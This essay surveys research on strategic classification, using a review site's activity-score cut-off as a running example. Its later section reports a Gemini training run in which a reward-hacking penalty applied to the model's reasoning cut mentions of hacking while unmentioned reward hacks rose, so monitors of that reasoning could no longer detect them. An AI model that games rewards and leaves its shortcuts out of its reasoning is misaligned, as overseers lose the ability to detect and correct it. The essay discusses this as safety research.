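In the spam game, only spammers change anything, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone respond, including people who deserve to be accepted. Its example is a school that considers how many books a family has at home because that number predicts how well a child will do. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with unread books.

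One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier *f* that returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The other, the Contestant, has cues *x* and may present different cues *x′* instead, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). The Contestant's payoff is

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

Going from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2. The Contestant's *best response* is the change that gives it the highest payoff. A Contestant that the classifier already accepts changes nothing. Any other Contestant finds the accepted cues with the lowest switching cost, and switches to them if that cost is less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the probability that its verdict on the presented cues matches the true state behind the original cues. The Jury must commit to its classifier first, so it should choose the one that works best after Contestants have responded.

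The best rule is easy to find if cues behave like goods with a price. Suppose people can exchange one review account for another by paying the difference in price, or for nothing if the new account is cheaper. An owner will pay for an accepted account if it costs less than 2 more than their own. However complicated the site's rule is, only the price of the cheapest account it accepts affects who gets in. If that price is *t*, everyone whose own account is worth more than *t* − 2 gets in. The site may as well accept every account with a price of at least *t*, and it can choose *t* by trying different values on old accounts whose state it knows.

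Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. The general form is

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = max(0, *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)),

where *c*₂ is what the new cues cost and *c*₁ is what the old ones are worth. They prove that with enough labelled examples, an efficient algorithm gets as close as desired to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against best responses. That accuracy may still be low. A cue that people can change for nothing doesn't affect the price, so the rule gives it no weight, however well it used to predict the state. If paid and genuine reviewers own equally valuable accounts, the site can't separate them by price at all.

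Other costs can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues construct cases in which every change costs either 1.5, and is worth making, or 2.5, and isn't. Finding the best rule for these cases, or even one with very close to the best accuracy, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But these are worst cases, and a builder with a few cues and a rough idea of their costs may never meet one.

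They also ran an experiment on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. Half of the reviews were spam. They used 15 cues, scaled to have the same spread, and gave each one a rough cost. Changing the number of words cost only 0.1 per unit, since spammers can write at whatever length they like. Removing a web address cost 1, because the spam may be useless without it. They then simulated the spammers' responses, deliberately using somewhat different costs from the ones they gave their algorithm. Even when the spammers faked only a little, the algorithm was more accurate than a standard linear classifier. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as another costly cue did better still over a wide range of settings. These results are good evidence that the method tolerates errors in the costs, but little evidence of how real spammers on Apontador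 would respond.

### Reviewers who can buy activity

In the reviewer example, suppose acceptance is worth 2 to every account owner, and faking each extra point on the activity score takes effort worth 1. A subject's *reach* is the furthest they can profitably move a cue. It equals the value of the better label divided by the effort needed per unit of change, which here gives 2 points. Owners whose accounts are more than 2 points below the cut-off leave their scores alone. Those within 2 points below it raise their scores exactly to the cut-off, because going higher would gain them nothing.

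With the cut-off at 5, every account scoring between 3 and 5 buys enough activity to reach 5. These include 100 of the 300 paid accounts but only 50 of the 300 genuine ones, since no genuine account scores below 4. The site now accepts every genuine account. It also accepts 150 paid ones, the 100 that bought activity plus 50 that already scored above 5. Errors rise from 100 to 150, or from one account in six to one in four.

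The scores now look odd, with no accounts between 3 and 5 and a quarter of all accounts at exactly 5. Two thirds of the accounts at 5 are paid, whereas before anyone moved, an account with that score was equally likely to be paid or genuine. If the site raised the cut-off to 5.01 without warning, the labels on all 150 accounts at 5 would flip, 100 of them correctly.

An operator can look for a pile of accounts at the cut-off with a gap just below it. This pattern suggests faking, and the width of the gap is an estimate of reach. Real data would be less tidy, since people differ in how much they value acceptance and how easily they can produce activity.

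The accounts pile up because the verdict changes abruptly at 5. Suppose instead that the site weighted each review in proportion to its account's score, and that the cost of faking rose with the square of the increase in score. Every owner would then buy the same amount of activity, stopping where a little more would cost as much as it brought in. Except for accounts near the maximum of 10, all scores would rise by the same amount and keep their order.

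If the site needs a cut-off, it can set a higher one in anticipation. At 7, it accepts everyone who originally scored above 5, and errors return to one in six. But 100 genuine reviewers now have to buy an average of one point each to get in. This raises the total cost to genuine reviewers from 25, with the cut-off at 5, to 100. Averaged over all 300 genuine reviewers, the cost rises from 1/12 to 1/3. Paid reviewers as a group spend less than before, 75 instead of 100, because fewer of them can reach the cut-off.

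### What honest subjects pay

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this problem by *social burden*, the average cost that deserving people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they do so. In the example, the burden is 1/12 with the cut-off at 5, and 3/4 with the cut-off at 7. The second figure is higher than the 1/3 that genuine reviewers actually spend because it includes what those who score between 4 and 5 would have to spend. They would need to buy more than 2 points, so they give up and the site rejects them.

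A cut-off of 6 would lower the burden to 1/3. Every cut-off from 6 to 8 gives an error rate of one in six, but at 6 the errors are all paid accounts that the site accepts, while at 8 they are all genuine accounts that it rejects.

Milli and colleagues prove a general trade-off between accuracy and burden. They assume that people can easily make themselves look less deserving, and that looking more deserving gets harder the greater the improvement. Then any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary best rule once people are faking must also impose a higher burden. Institutions that care about both should usually choose a cut-off between the ordinary one and the one most accurate against fakers. The burden can also fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, whose members start further from the cut-off or find it harder to move, and the difference grows as the institution improves its accuracy.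 They illustrate this with American credit scores. Even creditworthy people open credit lines they don't need to raise their scores.

### When faking gets cheaper

The site can keep raising its cut-off as activity becomes easier to fake, but only up to the maximum score of 10. In the table, acceptance is still worth 2, and the site uses the lowest cut-off that maximizes accuracy.

| Cost of one point | Reach | Cut-off | Best accuracy | Average spent by each genuine reviewer |
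|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 8 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 10 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 10 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 1/5 | 10 | any | 1/2 | 0 to 3/5 |

The cost of a point can fall by two thirds, to 1/3, without any loss of accuracy. If it falls further, to 1/5, the score becomes worthless because every paid account can then reach 10. A site that monitors only accuracy would get no warning of this. It should also track what genuine reviewers spend, which triples before accuracy starts to fall. At a reach of 6, genuine reviewers give up, on average, half the value of acceptance to obtain it.

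So far, everyone has had the same reach, but differences in reach matter more than its general level. Paid reviewers may have access to software that genuine customers wouldn't bother with. Let *p* be the reach of paid reviewers and *g* that of genuine ones. If the maximum score doesn't get in the way, the lowest possible error rate is

(2 + *p* − *g*) / 12,

for differences *p* − *g* from −2 to 4. When both can move 4 points, errors stay at one in six. If paid reviewers can move 4 points and genuine ones don't fake at all, errors rise to one half and the score is useless. If genuine reviewers can move 2 points further than paid ones, there are no errors at all. For example, a cut-off of 6 works perfectly if genuine reviewers have a reach of 2 and paid ones can't move.

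The last case is an example of what economists call signalling, after Michael Spence's 1973 work. A cue can be informative because the people it is meant to identify find it easier to produce than others do. Such a cue stops working when it becomes equally easy for everyone, even if nobody had been faking it before.

### Application letters and reviews since language models

A letter written for a particular job used to be this kind of cue. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. They used a language model to score how closely each application responded to the job description. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less. By March to July 2024, this figure had fallen to $14.85.

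Before language models, workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more closely tailored letter. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether a worker who got the job would complete it successfully.

Galdin and Silbert estimated what employers lose by simulating a market in which letters carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, but they lost almost nothing because they also paid lower wages. This is an extreme case, since the $14.85 shows that employers still gave some weight to letters in 2024.

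*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared how well tailored letters predicted whether an employer would contact the applicant before and after the platform launched its writing tool in April 2023. The relationship weakened by 51.8 percent, while the weight employers gave to workers' reputation scores rose by 22 percent. People who had written the most generic letters gained the most from the tool, so letters became more alike.

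The tool also affected workers who didn't use it. The relationship between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 35.8 percent for their letters, compared with 69.8 percent for letters written with the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so a letter carefully written without it also lost part of its value. Some of the workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but the data don't include this.

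Both papers use data from the same platform, so they don't confirm each other independently. GPT-4 also came out a month before the tool, and comparing periods can't fully separate their effects. Still, employers' response to the cue fell by about half, which is strong evidence that it became less useful. The consequences for the market are less clear. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, but they consider this result preliminary.

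In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people tried to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model and were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially poor at spotting fake negative ones. The study doesn't measure how much easier faking has become, but it suggests that reading the text alone won't help a review site much. Account history may still help, unless it is mostly text that a model could have written.

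### Whether subjects know the rule

Even when the cut-off is secret, fakers can often find it by testing the rule, and then move exactly to it. With a single score from 0 to 10, ten test accounts are enough to locate the review site's cut-off to within a hundredth of a point, using the same repeated halving that proves the label must jump.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies the harder problem of a filter that uses thousands of words. The attacker doesn't know how the filter weights each word but can send messages to a test account and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts with an ordinary email that gets through and changes it into the spam message one word at a time, undoing any change that makes the filter block it. When no single change works, the attacker tries replacing two of the remaining differences from the spam with one new difference. Lowd and Meek prove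 that, for a filter that adds up word weights, the number of words that differ between the result and the original spam is at most twice the minimum needed to get past the filter.

They tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise took at most 17 percent more effort than the minimum, and it never took more than 50 percent more. An attacker who used only the 1,000 most common English words typically needed about 10,000 test messages for one type of filter and 25,000 for another. In 16 to 28 percent of runs, depending on the filter, the attacker couldn't find a useful starting point, although trying a different pair of emails would probably have solved this. So secrecy makes faking harder but doesn't prevent it, and how much harder depends on how many free tests the system allows.

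Telling people how a model classifies them can reduce its performance in practice. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. They first measured how hard it was to change particular habits, such as the number of calls made in a week, by paying participants to change them. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than its variability. They then offered rewards to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners, and told some of them how the rule worked. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard models by 23 percent on average, compared with about 8 percent for models that accounted for how hard each habit was to change.

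This is better evidence than the simulations, because real people faked real cues for money. It also shows that a builder can measure reach instead of guessing it. But the rewards were small, up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, and people might try much harder to fake cues for a loan.

### Whether subjects respond as the model predicts

People can know that a rule exists and still misjudge how much weight it gives each cue. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) examines this bias in people who face a classifier, and reports support for it from user studies. Such people put too much effort into some cues and too little into others. This can help the institution if they waste effort on cues that hardly count, but it can also leave the institution worse off than fully rational fakers would.

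*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds other biases known from psychology. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, judge outcomes against their own expectations, and overestimate small chances. Someone far below a cut-off may give up even though faking would benefit them, while someone else may fake more than necessary out of fear of rejection. Lv and colleagues call the resulting mistakes over-defence, when a classifier guards against faking that doesn't happen, and under-defence, when subjects fake more than it allows for.

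The review site could make both mistakes. If it sets the cut-off at 7 to allow for a reach of 2 and nobody fakes, it rejects half the genuine accounts. Its error rate is then one in four, the same as with a cut-off of 5 when everyone fakes with a reach of 2. A cut-off of 6 is safer when the site is unsure, because the error rate is one in six for any shared reach from 0 to 2. But if the reach is 5, a cut-off of 6 accepts 250 of the 300 paid accounts. This cut-off also does badly if only the paid reviewers fake. With a reach of 2 for them and 0 for genuine reviewers, the error rate rises to one in three.

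In simulations on Adult, a standard dataset, Lv and colleagues found that a classifier designed for rational subjects was 78.5 percent accurate when subjects were rational and 72.4 percent accurate when they were biased. A classifier designed for biased subjects was 81.5 percent accurate with them but only 75.3 percent accurate with rational ones. The simulated biased subjects followed much the same psychological theory used to design the second classifier, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real people. Still, the results show that wrongly assuming subjects are rational, or that they are biased, can lower accuracy by several points.

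A rule may also change the cost of faking. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies institutions that are unsure how their current decisions will affect that cost later. For instance, once a review site starts rewarding activity, people have a reason to sell it, and competition between sellers could lower the price. By publishing a rule based on the old price, the site would then have enabled people to fake more than they could before.

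## What happens when the classifier is retrained against fakers

The review site can choose a cut-off without predicting how people will respond. It can publish one, let people react, collect the changed scores, find out which accounts were paid, and fit a new cut-off to that data. People then react to the new cut-off. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, ask whether this "seemingly never ending game" can reach a point where neither side has any reason to change.

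### A cut-off that climbs and stops

Suppose activity scores move in steps of 0.1 and everyone has a reach of 2. Each round brings 600 new accounts with the same spread of true scores as before. At the end of the round, the site learns which accounts were paid. It keeps its old cut-off unless another would have made fewer errors on the recorded scores. In that case it switches to the cut-off that would have made the fewest, choosing the lowest if several tie.

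The site starts with a cut-off of 5 and makes 150 errors, as before. On the recorded scores, any cut-off from 5.1 to 6 would have made only 100 errors, because it would have rejected the accounts at exactly 5, most of which were paid. So the site moves to 5.1. The next owners buy a tenth of a point more, and the site makes 145 errors instead of the 100 it expected. At 5.2 it makes 140. After ten retrainings, the cut-off is 6 and errors have fallen to 100, or one in six. At least as many genuine accounts as paid ones score exactly 6, so rejecting them would not reduce errors, and the site stops raising the cut-off. Along the way it makes 275 more errors than it would have made by starting at 6.

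The rule about keeping the old cut-off affects the result. Once the cut-off is 6, every account with a true score from 4 to 5.9 has moved up, so all cut-offs from 4 to 6 fit the recorded scores equally well. A program that always chose the lowest would return the cut-off to 4, let in 200 paid accounts in the next round, and then start raising the cut-off again. A program that always chose the highest would raise it from 5 to 6 in one step and keep it there.

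### Stable and optimal rules

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced its two main definitions in 2020, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) builds on them. Let *x* be the model's settings, such as a cut-off, and let *D*(*x*) be the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss *ℓ*(*x*; *z*) measures how badly the model does on one case *z*.

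A *stable point* is a setting *x*\* that gives the lowest average of *ℓ*(*x*; *z*) when *z* comes from *D*(*x*\*). The site compares all settings on the same data, so retraining changes nothing. An *optimal point* is a setting *x* that gives the lowest average of *ℓ*(*x*; *z*) when *z* comes from *D*(*x*). Each setting is evaluated on the data it produces, so no other setting would do better after people had responded to it.

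With a reach of 2, a cut-off of 6 is both stable and optimal. If the cost of faking halves, the reach becomes 4 and the stable cut-off is no longer optimal. The cut-off climbs from 5 to 7 and stops there, with 150 errors. The accounts at 7 include the 150 paid accounts whose true scores were 3 or more and a slightly larger number of genuine ones, so the site sees no gain in rejecting them all. A cut-off of 8 would make only 100 errors once people had responded, because paid accounts with true scores between 3 and 4 could no longer reach it. But on the scores recorded while the cut-off was 7, it appears to make 200 errors, because it would reject every account at 7 and the genuine accounts just above.

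The cut-off of 8 is also stable, so a site that started there would stay. A site that starts at 5 ends up at 7 and stays there unless it experiments or works out in advance how people will respond, as the site does in the single-round models.

### When retraining converges

Whether repeated retraining settles depends on how strongly the model affects the data. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. The actual delay is 12 minutes minus half the forecast. If the app first forecasts 0 and then forecasts the previous delay each time, its forecasts go 0, 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and so on, towards 8. Each step halves the distance to 8, which is stable because a forecast of 8 produces a delay of 8.

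If drivers react twice as strongly, the delay is 12 minus the whole forecast. The forecasts then go 0, 12, 0, 12 forever. A stable forecast of 6 still exists, but retraining doesn't reach it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this, which Anagnostides and colleagues summarise with the ratio

*ρ* = *L* × *β* / *α*.

*L* is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change, and *α* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If *ρ* is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a stable point, with each round shrinking the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion. If *ρ* is 1, retraining may not converge. The app's loss is half the squared error, so *α* = *β* = 1, and *ρ* is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

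A designer can increase *α* by adding a term that penalises extreme settings, but this may also remove the useful stable points. The theorem doesn't cover the review site, because a count of errors jumps as the cut-off moves and lacks the curvature the theorem requires. The site's cut-off settled for reasons particular to the example.

Anagnostides and colleagues showed in January 2026 that when *ρ* is above 1, no fast method is likely to find stable points in general, whether plain retraining or something cleverer. Finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known fast solution. For a tolerance of 0.001 on their scale, hard cases exist with *ρ* no higher than about 1.07, even when the loss is a squared error and the data shift in proportion to the settings. They also prove, without relying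 on any unproven assumption, that in the worst case every method needs exponentially many retrainings. They do have a fast algorithm for *ρ* extremely close to 1, so the problem goes from easy to hard abruptly.

A common shortcut in strategic classification is to change the label of one set of cues at a time until no single change helps. Reaching such a rule can also be hard. These results all concern worst cases with many settings. The review site has one cut-off with about a hundred possible values, so it could try them all.

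### What keeps the loop from settling

Retraining can push the cut-off to the top of the scale. Suppose 360 of the 600 accounts are paid and everyone has a reach of 10. Every owner can now meet any cut-off, so retraining raises it until it reaches 10 and every account scores 10. Accepting them all makes 360 errors and rejecting them all makes 240, so the site rejects everyone. Nobody then has a reason to buy activity, so the next round's scores aren't faked. A cut-off of 6 looks excellent on those scores, and retraining starts to raise it again.

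New cues can also restart the loop. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe a detector that flags a computer as infected if it sends too many emails. The attacker sends fewer to stay below the limit and the operator lowers the limit, but neither can continue indefinitely. Sending almost no spam earns the attacker nothing, and a very low limit flags too many healthy computers. The two sides may settle between these extremes, with each infected machine sending less spam than before. If the remaining error rate is too high, the operator has to add another cue, such as the sequence of system calls a program makes, or make the existing one harder to change. In simulations, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that a cue that works well at first may fail in the long run, and they suggest estimating its performance at equilibrium before paying to collect it. On the review site, adding account age as a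 cue would restart the loop as paid reviewers started buying old accounts.

The retraining loop also needs true labels. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives learning methods that make only finitely many mistakes and encounter only finitely many fakers. It assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes' true cues with a gap on either side, that the effort of faking is proportional to the distance moved and known to both sides, and that the learner finds out the true label after every decision. It gives examples where the guarantees fail if any of these assumptions is missing. An earlier method, the strategic perceptron, can stop making mistakes while subjects go on faking forever.

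The review site fails the first condition because its classes overlap, and it may well fail the last. If it takes a month to find out who was paid, the ten retrainings take ten months. If faking becomes cheaper in that time and the reach rises to 4, the stopping point moves from 6 to 7 before the site reaches it. If the site never finds out who was paid, it might use its own verdicts as labels. A cut-off of 5 would then appear to make no errors, because every account it accepts would count as genuine. Retraining would never change the cut-off, and the site would keep making 150 errors a round.

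### A game with no stable fixed rule

The cycle on the ten-point scale can be reduced to a game with two choices on each side. Of 100 accounts, 40 are genuine and score high, and 60 are paid and score low. A paid reviewer can fake a high score, which subtracts 1 from their payoff, while being accepted adds 2. The site can either trust the score, accepting high scorers and rejecting low scorers, or reject everyone. Each cell gives the number of accounts the site judges correctly, followed by the payoff to each paid reviewer.

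| | Paid reviewers don't fake | Paid reviewers fake |
|---|---|---|
| Site trusts the score | 100 right; 0 | 40 right; 1 |
| Site rejects everyone | 60 right; 0 | 60 right; −1 |

In every cell of the table, one side would gain by switching. If the site trusts the score, paid reviewers fake. If they fake, the site does better by rejecting everyone. Faking then wastes money, so the reviewers stop, and the site does better by trusting the score again. Retraining therefore cycles through the cells endlessly.

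Randomizing restores an equilibrium. Suppose the site trusts the score half the time, at random, and two thirds of the paid reviewers fake. Faking now costs 1 and brings in 1 on average, so paid reviewers gain nothing by changing. There are 40 genuine and 40 paid accounts with high scores, so the site gets 60 accounts right whichever rule it uses, and it gains nothing by changing either. It would also get 60 right by always rejecting everyone, so the equilibrium is stable but no more accurate than that.

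The site can do better if it commits in advance to trusting the score slightly less than half the time, and keeps to that. Faking is then no longer worth it, so nobody does it, and the site gets almost 80 accounts right. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a similar example with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, in which every fixed rule is right half the time and a committed random rule is right three quarters of the time.

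The promise is hard to keep because, once nobody fakes, the site could get all 100 right by trusting every score. Braverman and Garg prove that, for any single cue with reasonably simple faking costs, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the institution could improve its accuracy further by breaking its promise. A site that retrains automatically will break it, because fitting a rule to honest scores gives a fixed cut-off.

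### When randomizing helps

Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend on faking. They show that, for simple cost functions, a random rule can achieve the best possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to fake. Under this rule, the chance of acceptance rises with the score, but never faster than the cost of raising the score.

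On the review site with a reach of 2, the chance of acceptance may rise by one half per point. The site can accept nobody below 4 and everyone above 6, with the chance rising steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Buying activity then never brings in more than it costs. The site makes 100 errors on average, the same as with a fixed cut-off of 6, but genuine reviewers spend nothing instead of an average of 1/3 each.

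The chance has to rise more slowly for larger reaches. The table compares the best fixed cut-off with the most accurate random rule that gives nobody a reason to fake, using the original 300 genuine and 300 paid accounts.

| Reach | Errors with the best fixed cut-off | Average errors with the random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 113 |
| 6 | 100 | 133 |
| 8 | 200 | 156 |
| 10 | 300 | 180 |

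At reaches of 4 and 6, the random rule is less accurate, but it spares genuine reviewers the cost of buying activity. It becomes more accurate once the cut-off needed to keep out paid accounts would be above the top of the scale. At a reach of 10, where every fixed rule is useless, it still classifies 70 percent of accounts correctly.

Randomizing decisions faces practical obstacles. The law may require identical applicants to get identical decisions. When several colleges use the same exam score, each has little reason to randomize for the benefit of the others. A reviewer who can resubmit after a rejection will eventually get through any rule that gives a reasonable chance of acceptance, which changes the value of faking. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the cue before the institution sees it, so that the institution is not tempted to use the exact value. They construct cases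 where a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy cues than with exact ones, and also treats groups more equally when they differ in how easily they can fake the cue.

### Randomizing while still learning

So far the site has known how accounts respond and only had to choose a rule. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a learner that faces subjects an adversary picks one at a time. The learner draws a rule at random and shows it to the subject, who may then switch to one of a limited number of other sets of cues. Afterwards the learner sees the resulting cues and the true label.

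If one of the candidate rules would make no mistakes, randomizing helps only in short runs. Let *d* be the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best learner if nobody faked, and let *Δ* be the largest number of alternatives any subject can switch to. Without randomness, the adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *Δ*. With *d* = 5 and *Δ* = 100, that is about 500, ignoring constants. Over the first 1,000 subjects, randomizing can lower this to about 70, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. After about *d* × *Δ*², or 50,000, subjects, even a randomized learner can't guarantee fewer than about 500 mistakes.

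When the list of rules is finite, their learner spends most rounds picking at random from the rules that haven't yet made a known mistake. In a few rounds, it announces that it will accept the subject regardless of cues, so the subject has no reason to fake and the learner can check every remaining rule against honest cues. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 subjects, about 2.6 percent of rounds would have this guaranteed acceptance. A review site could copy this by accepting a small random sample of accounts unconditionally and telling their owners in advance, though it would publish some paid reviews as a result.

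The results are better when no candidate rule is perfect. The usual measure is then regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner can keep regret from growing any faster than it does when nobody fakes. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 subjects, their bound is about 260 extra mistakes, compared with about 2,000 from one of the best earlier bounds, again ignoring constant factors. In general, the learner can achieve this rate only if it is free to use rules outside the candidate list.

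These guarantees depend on showing each subject the rule before they respond. If subjects know only the odds of each rule, regret can grow in proportion to the number of subjects. In the two-by-two game, by contrast, hiding the draw deters faking, because a paid reviewer who knew that the site was about to trust the score would fake every time. In the online setting, randomness makes it harder for the adversary to pick a subject that the next rule will get wrong, and it lets the learner see honest cues.

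### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

On the review site, if everyone can inflate their score by the same amount, raising the cut-off keeps the score as accurate as it was when nobody faked. This stops working once faking is so easy that the cut-off would have to exceed the top of the scale. The popular version is therefore too strong for this case.

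Goodhart's own version holds up better. In the first round, accounts at exactly 5 went from half paid to about two thirds paid, so anyone still relying on the old proportion would have been wrong about them. Retraining produced a new regularity that was usable but cost genuine reviewers money. The collapse isn't inevitable, though. Under the random rule, the score affects every verdict, yet the old relationship between scores and states survives because nobody has a reason to disturb it. The law is therefore a good reason to measure a cue again after putting it to use, but we can't rely on it to predict the result.

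### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Training an AI model can have a similar effect without anyone trying to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61 percent, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

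Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about the run, which was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The 61 percent refers to how often words related to hacking appeared, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. If that means 26 percent more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from only two runs.

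The result resembles faking because a cue changed while the behaviour it indicated did not improve. Someone monitoring the model could have used a mention of a shortcut as evidence that the model had taken one. After the penalty, the absence of such a mention was weaker evidence of good behaviour than before, just as a score of 5 was weaker evidence of an honest reviewer.

The mechanism is different, though. A paid reviewer weighs the cost of activity against the value of acceptance and chooses to buy the activity. In the training run, the updates made penalised text less likely, and the figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. There is also no obvious equivalent of reach, because the model used up nothing by leaving out a word. Google also controlled the pressure and could keep the penalty away from the reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google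 doesn't penalise what its models write there. A review site can't remove the pressure on its activity score while using the score to decide what to publish.

Google could detect the change because it had the solutions as well as the written reasoning. Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

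## Checking cues and choosing ones that are costly to fake

Unlike Google, the review site has only one cue, an activity score that people can buy. It can look for a cue that paid reviewers find harder to produce, or start checking whether the activity is real.

### Why a cue must cost the wrong group more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell two groups of applicants apart before hiring them. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and workers in the other are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but the employer can see how much each applicant has. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2.

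Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the cut-off raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs the less productive workers 1.5, so they get no education, and the more productive ones 0.75, so they get exactly 1.5 units. The employer can then correctly identify which group each worker belongs to, as with any other cut-off between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would face the same choice at every cut-off, and the employer would learn nothing from their choices.

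A cue can separate two groups perfectly and still leave both worse off than they would be without it. Without a cue, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 1.5 if the groups are equally large. With an education cut-off of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education. A cut-off of 1.1 would let the more productive workers keep 1.45 and separate the groups just as well, so the employer has no reason to set it higher.

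The review site therefore has to compare what a cue costs genuine customers with what it costs paid reviewers. A $50 joining fee can't be faked, but a seller can pay it out of a marketing budget, while most people who want to review a kettle would leave rather than pay. Several years of ordinary purchases are a better cue, because genuine customers already have them and a paid reviewer would have to buy things they don't want, at least until sellers start refunding the purchases.

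The cue must also be informative about the state. When application letters on Freelancer.com became easy to write, employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Relying on reputation may not help employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Before language models, the correlation between letter tailoring and ability was 0.55, which corresponds to about 30 percent of the variation.

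### Changing a cue by changing the state

Some people respond to a selection rule by acquiring the quality it is meant to detect. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get hired also become more skilled. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill.

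The company's records could look the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated either way. To find out which case applies, the company could encourage a random half of a group to contribute and test everyone's skill later. Miller and colleagues prove that this problem can't be avoided in general, because any method that reliably designs rules to make people improve could also be used to work out which variables cause which.

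A cue can encourage improvement even if it doesn't cause the state it indicates. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can make students study if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a student who can study, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

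Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If only the test counts, the student gets more from cheating. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating adds 1.5, so the student studies. Studying adds more than either kind of cheating whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

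No weights would work if an hour of cheating added 5 points. A student could spend two hours studying and add 4 points to each mark, or spend an hour on each kind of cheating and add 5 to each, so cheating would raise the score more under any rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in their model, some weighted sum of the cues produces the effort the teacher wants unless a swap like this is possible.

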